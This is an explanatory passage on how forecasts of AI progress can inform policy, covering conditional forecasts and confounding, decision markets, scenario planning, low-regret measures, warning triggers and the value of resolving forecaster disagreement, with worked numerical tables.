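When a forecast changes what people do, there may be no single number that would be right once published. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 40% if a government does nothing and 10% if it takes precautions, and that it takes precautions only when the official forecast is at least 30%. Any forecast of 30% or more then leads to a true chance of 10%, and any lower forecast leads to a true chance of 40%, so every forecast is wrong. But a forecaster who says "40% without precautions and 10% with them" is right whatever the government does.

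Conditional forecasts are also more useful for making decisions. Sarma and colleagues note that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help an official judge whether a particular policy would change that chance. They recommend asking how timelines would vary with investment, strategic or diplomatic choices.

The answers can be misleading, though, because governments don't choose policies at random. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious AI accident, and a government has an 80% chance of slowing AI development if the accident happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Suppose also that slowing down halves the risk of a later catastrophe whether or not the accident happens.

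| | Catastrophe without a slowdown | Catastrophe with a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| After an accident | 20% | 10% |
| No accident | 2% | 1% |
| Overall conditional forecast | 3% | 7% |

The accurate conditional forecasts, in the last row, make slowing down look dangerous because two-thirds of slowdowns follow an accident, compared with about 5% of the cases without a slowdown. *Prediction market does not imply causation*, by the blogger dynomight, describes a real market from 2022 with the same problem. The market implied an 18% chance of a nuclear launch that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4% if it did not. Traders may have thought a no-fly zone would cause escalation, or that declaring one would reveal that NATO's leaders were aggressive in other ways.

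One remedy is to ask separately about each situation, as in the first two rows of the table. This works only if the forecaster includes every important factor that affects both the policy and the outcome, and just ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI systems could forecast all of these combinations cheaply, although these systems were still weaker on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

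Randomising the decision is more reliable, because a coin flip is unrelated to accidents or leaders' temperaments. Dynomight suggests deciding by coin flip only one time in 20 and cancelling all bets the rest of the time. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a similar system for predicting which scientific findings will hold up when other researchers repeat the study. The system selects studies at random and divides the payout by the probability of selection, so forecasters have as much reason to be honest about a study that is unlikely to be chosen as about a likely one. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that forecasters may gain by misreporting whenever a fixed rule, with no randomness, always picks the option with the best forecast. But governments are unlikely to decide on a national slowdown by coin flip.

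A choice like that requires reasoning through the causes. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does this for the common fear that China would overtake a slower United States. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. If US companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to learn from it, so the gap might barely change. This argument is more informative than a bare conditional probability because critics can dispute each step. It is still one analyst's estimate, and nobody can score it unless the United States slows down.

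### RAND's alternative

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues propose using forecasts to build scenarios instead of planning for a single date. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Governments could likewise work out what they would do if AI took over AI research within two years, or if progress stalled.

The review sorts policies by how much they depend on when powerful AI arrives. Hiring technical experts, building the capacity to test AI systems and setting up forums for international talks are useful on almost any timeline. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if powerful AI is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it is not.

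*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, applies a similar test. Each measure must be cheap or clearly beneficial even if automated AI research turns out to be unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, so people who disagree about the forecasts can agree on part of the response. Englander points out in a comment that such policies may do too little if the risk is high. *Enough about AI timelines* argues that a pause in AI development is the policy that works on any timeline. But a pause would be very costly if AI were harmless or far away, so it fails the think tank's test.

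For policies that do depend on the date, Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on which observations should lead officials to reconsider. Their examples are AI that completes several-week software projects on its own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. They advise against making the response automatic, because people usually dispute what a threshold means when AI reaches it. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy.

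Triggers still require forecasts, because each one has to come early enough for people to respond. Suppose a government sets a trigger three doublings of the time horizon before the level it fears. That gives about 21 months' warning at METR's long-run pace of about seven months per doubling, but only about 11 at the November 2026 pace of 3.6 months. Sarma and colleagues say that expanding retraining programmes and unemployment insurance takes years of legislative and administrative work, so the trigger would come too late for those measures at either pace. According to the review, many of the preparations it proposes would also not be ready in time on the shortest timelines.

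### When precision matters

Suppose one forecaster gives a 5% chance that AI will take over AI research before 2029, and another gives 40% (both figures are invented). A government is considering whether to hire a staff of experts to test AI systems, and whether to delay all new frontier models by one year. Either precaution would prevent harm only if AI does take over AI research before 2029.

| | Testing staff | One-year delay |
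|---|---|---|
| Cost | $0.1 billion | $50 billion |
| Harm prevented if AI arrives early | $10 billion | $250 billion |
| Worth the cost above | 1% | 20% |
| Expected net benefit at 5% | $0.4 billion | −$37.5 billion |
| Expected net benefit at 40% | $3.9 billion | $50 billion |

The government should hire the testing staff whichever forecaster is right, so learning which one is right wouldn't change that decision. It should impose the delay if the probability is 40%, but not if it is 5%. If it trusts the two forecasters equally, its own probability is 22.5%, and the delay has an expected net benefit of $6.25 billion. If it could first learn which forecast to trust, it would impose the delay only in the 40% case, and the expected net benefit would rise to $25 billion. Learning this before deciding on the delay is therefore worth the difference, $18.75 billion.

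Whether the precaution works matters just as much. If the delay prevented only half as much harm, it would be worthwhile only at probabilities above 40%, and even the more worried forecaster would have no reason to support it. A measure can also have much less effect than its size suggests. Anthropic's six weeks, for example, may have gained two or three days.

Some of the largest decisions depend on when AGI will arrive. Lawfare argues that if AGI arrives a decade later than 2027, desperate measures to win a race to build it become unnecessary. A country that takes such measures because of a wrong forecast may accept serious risks for no benefit.

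For people who give extinction enormous weight, the forecast date can stop affecting the decision. If the harm in the second column were 10,000 times as large, the delay would be justified at any probability above 0.002%, and both forecasters would support it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward is reason enough to believe in God. More accurate timelines would not settle that dispute, because it is about how much weight to give an extreme outcome.
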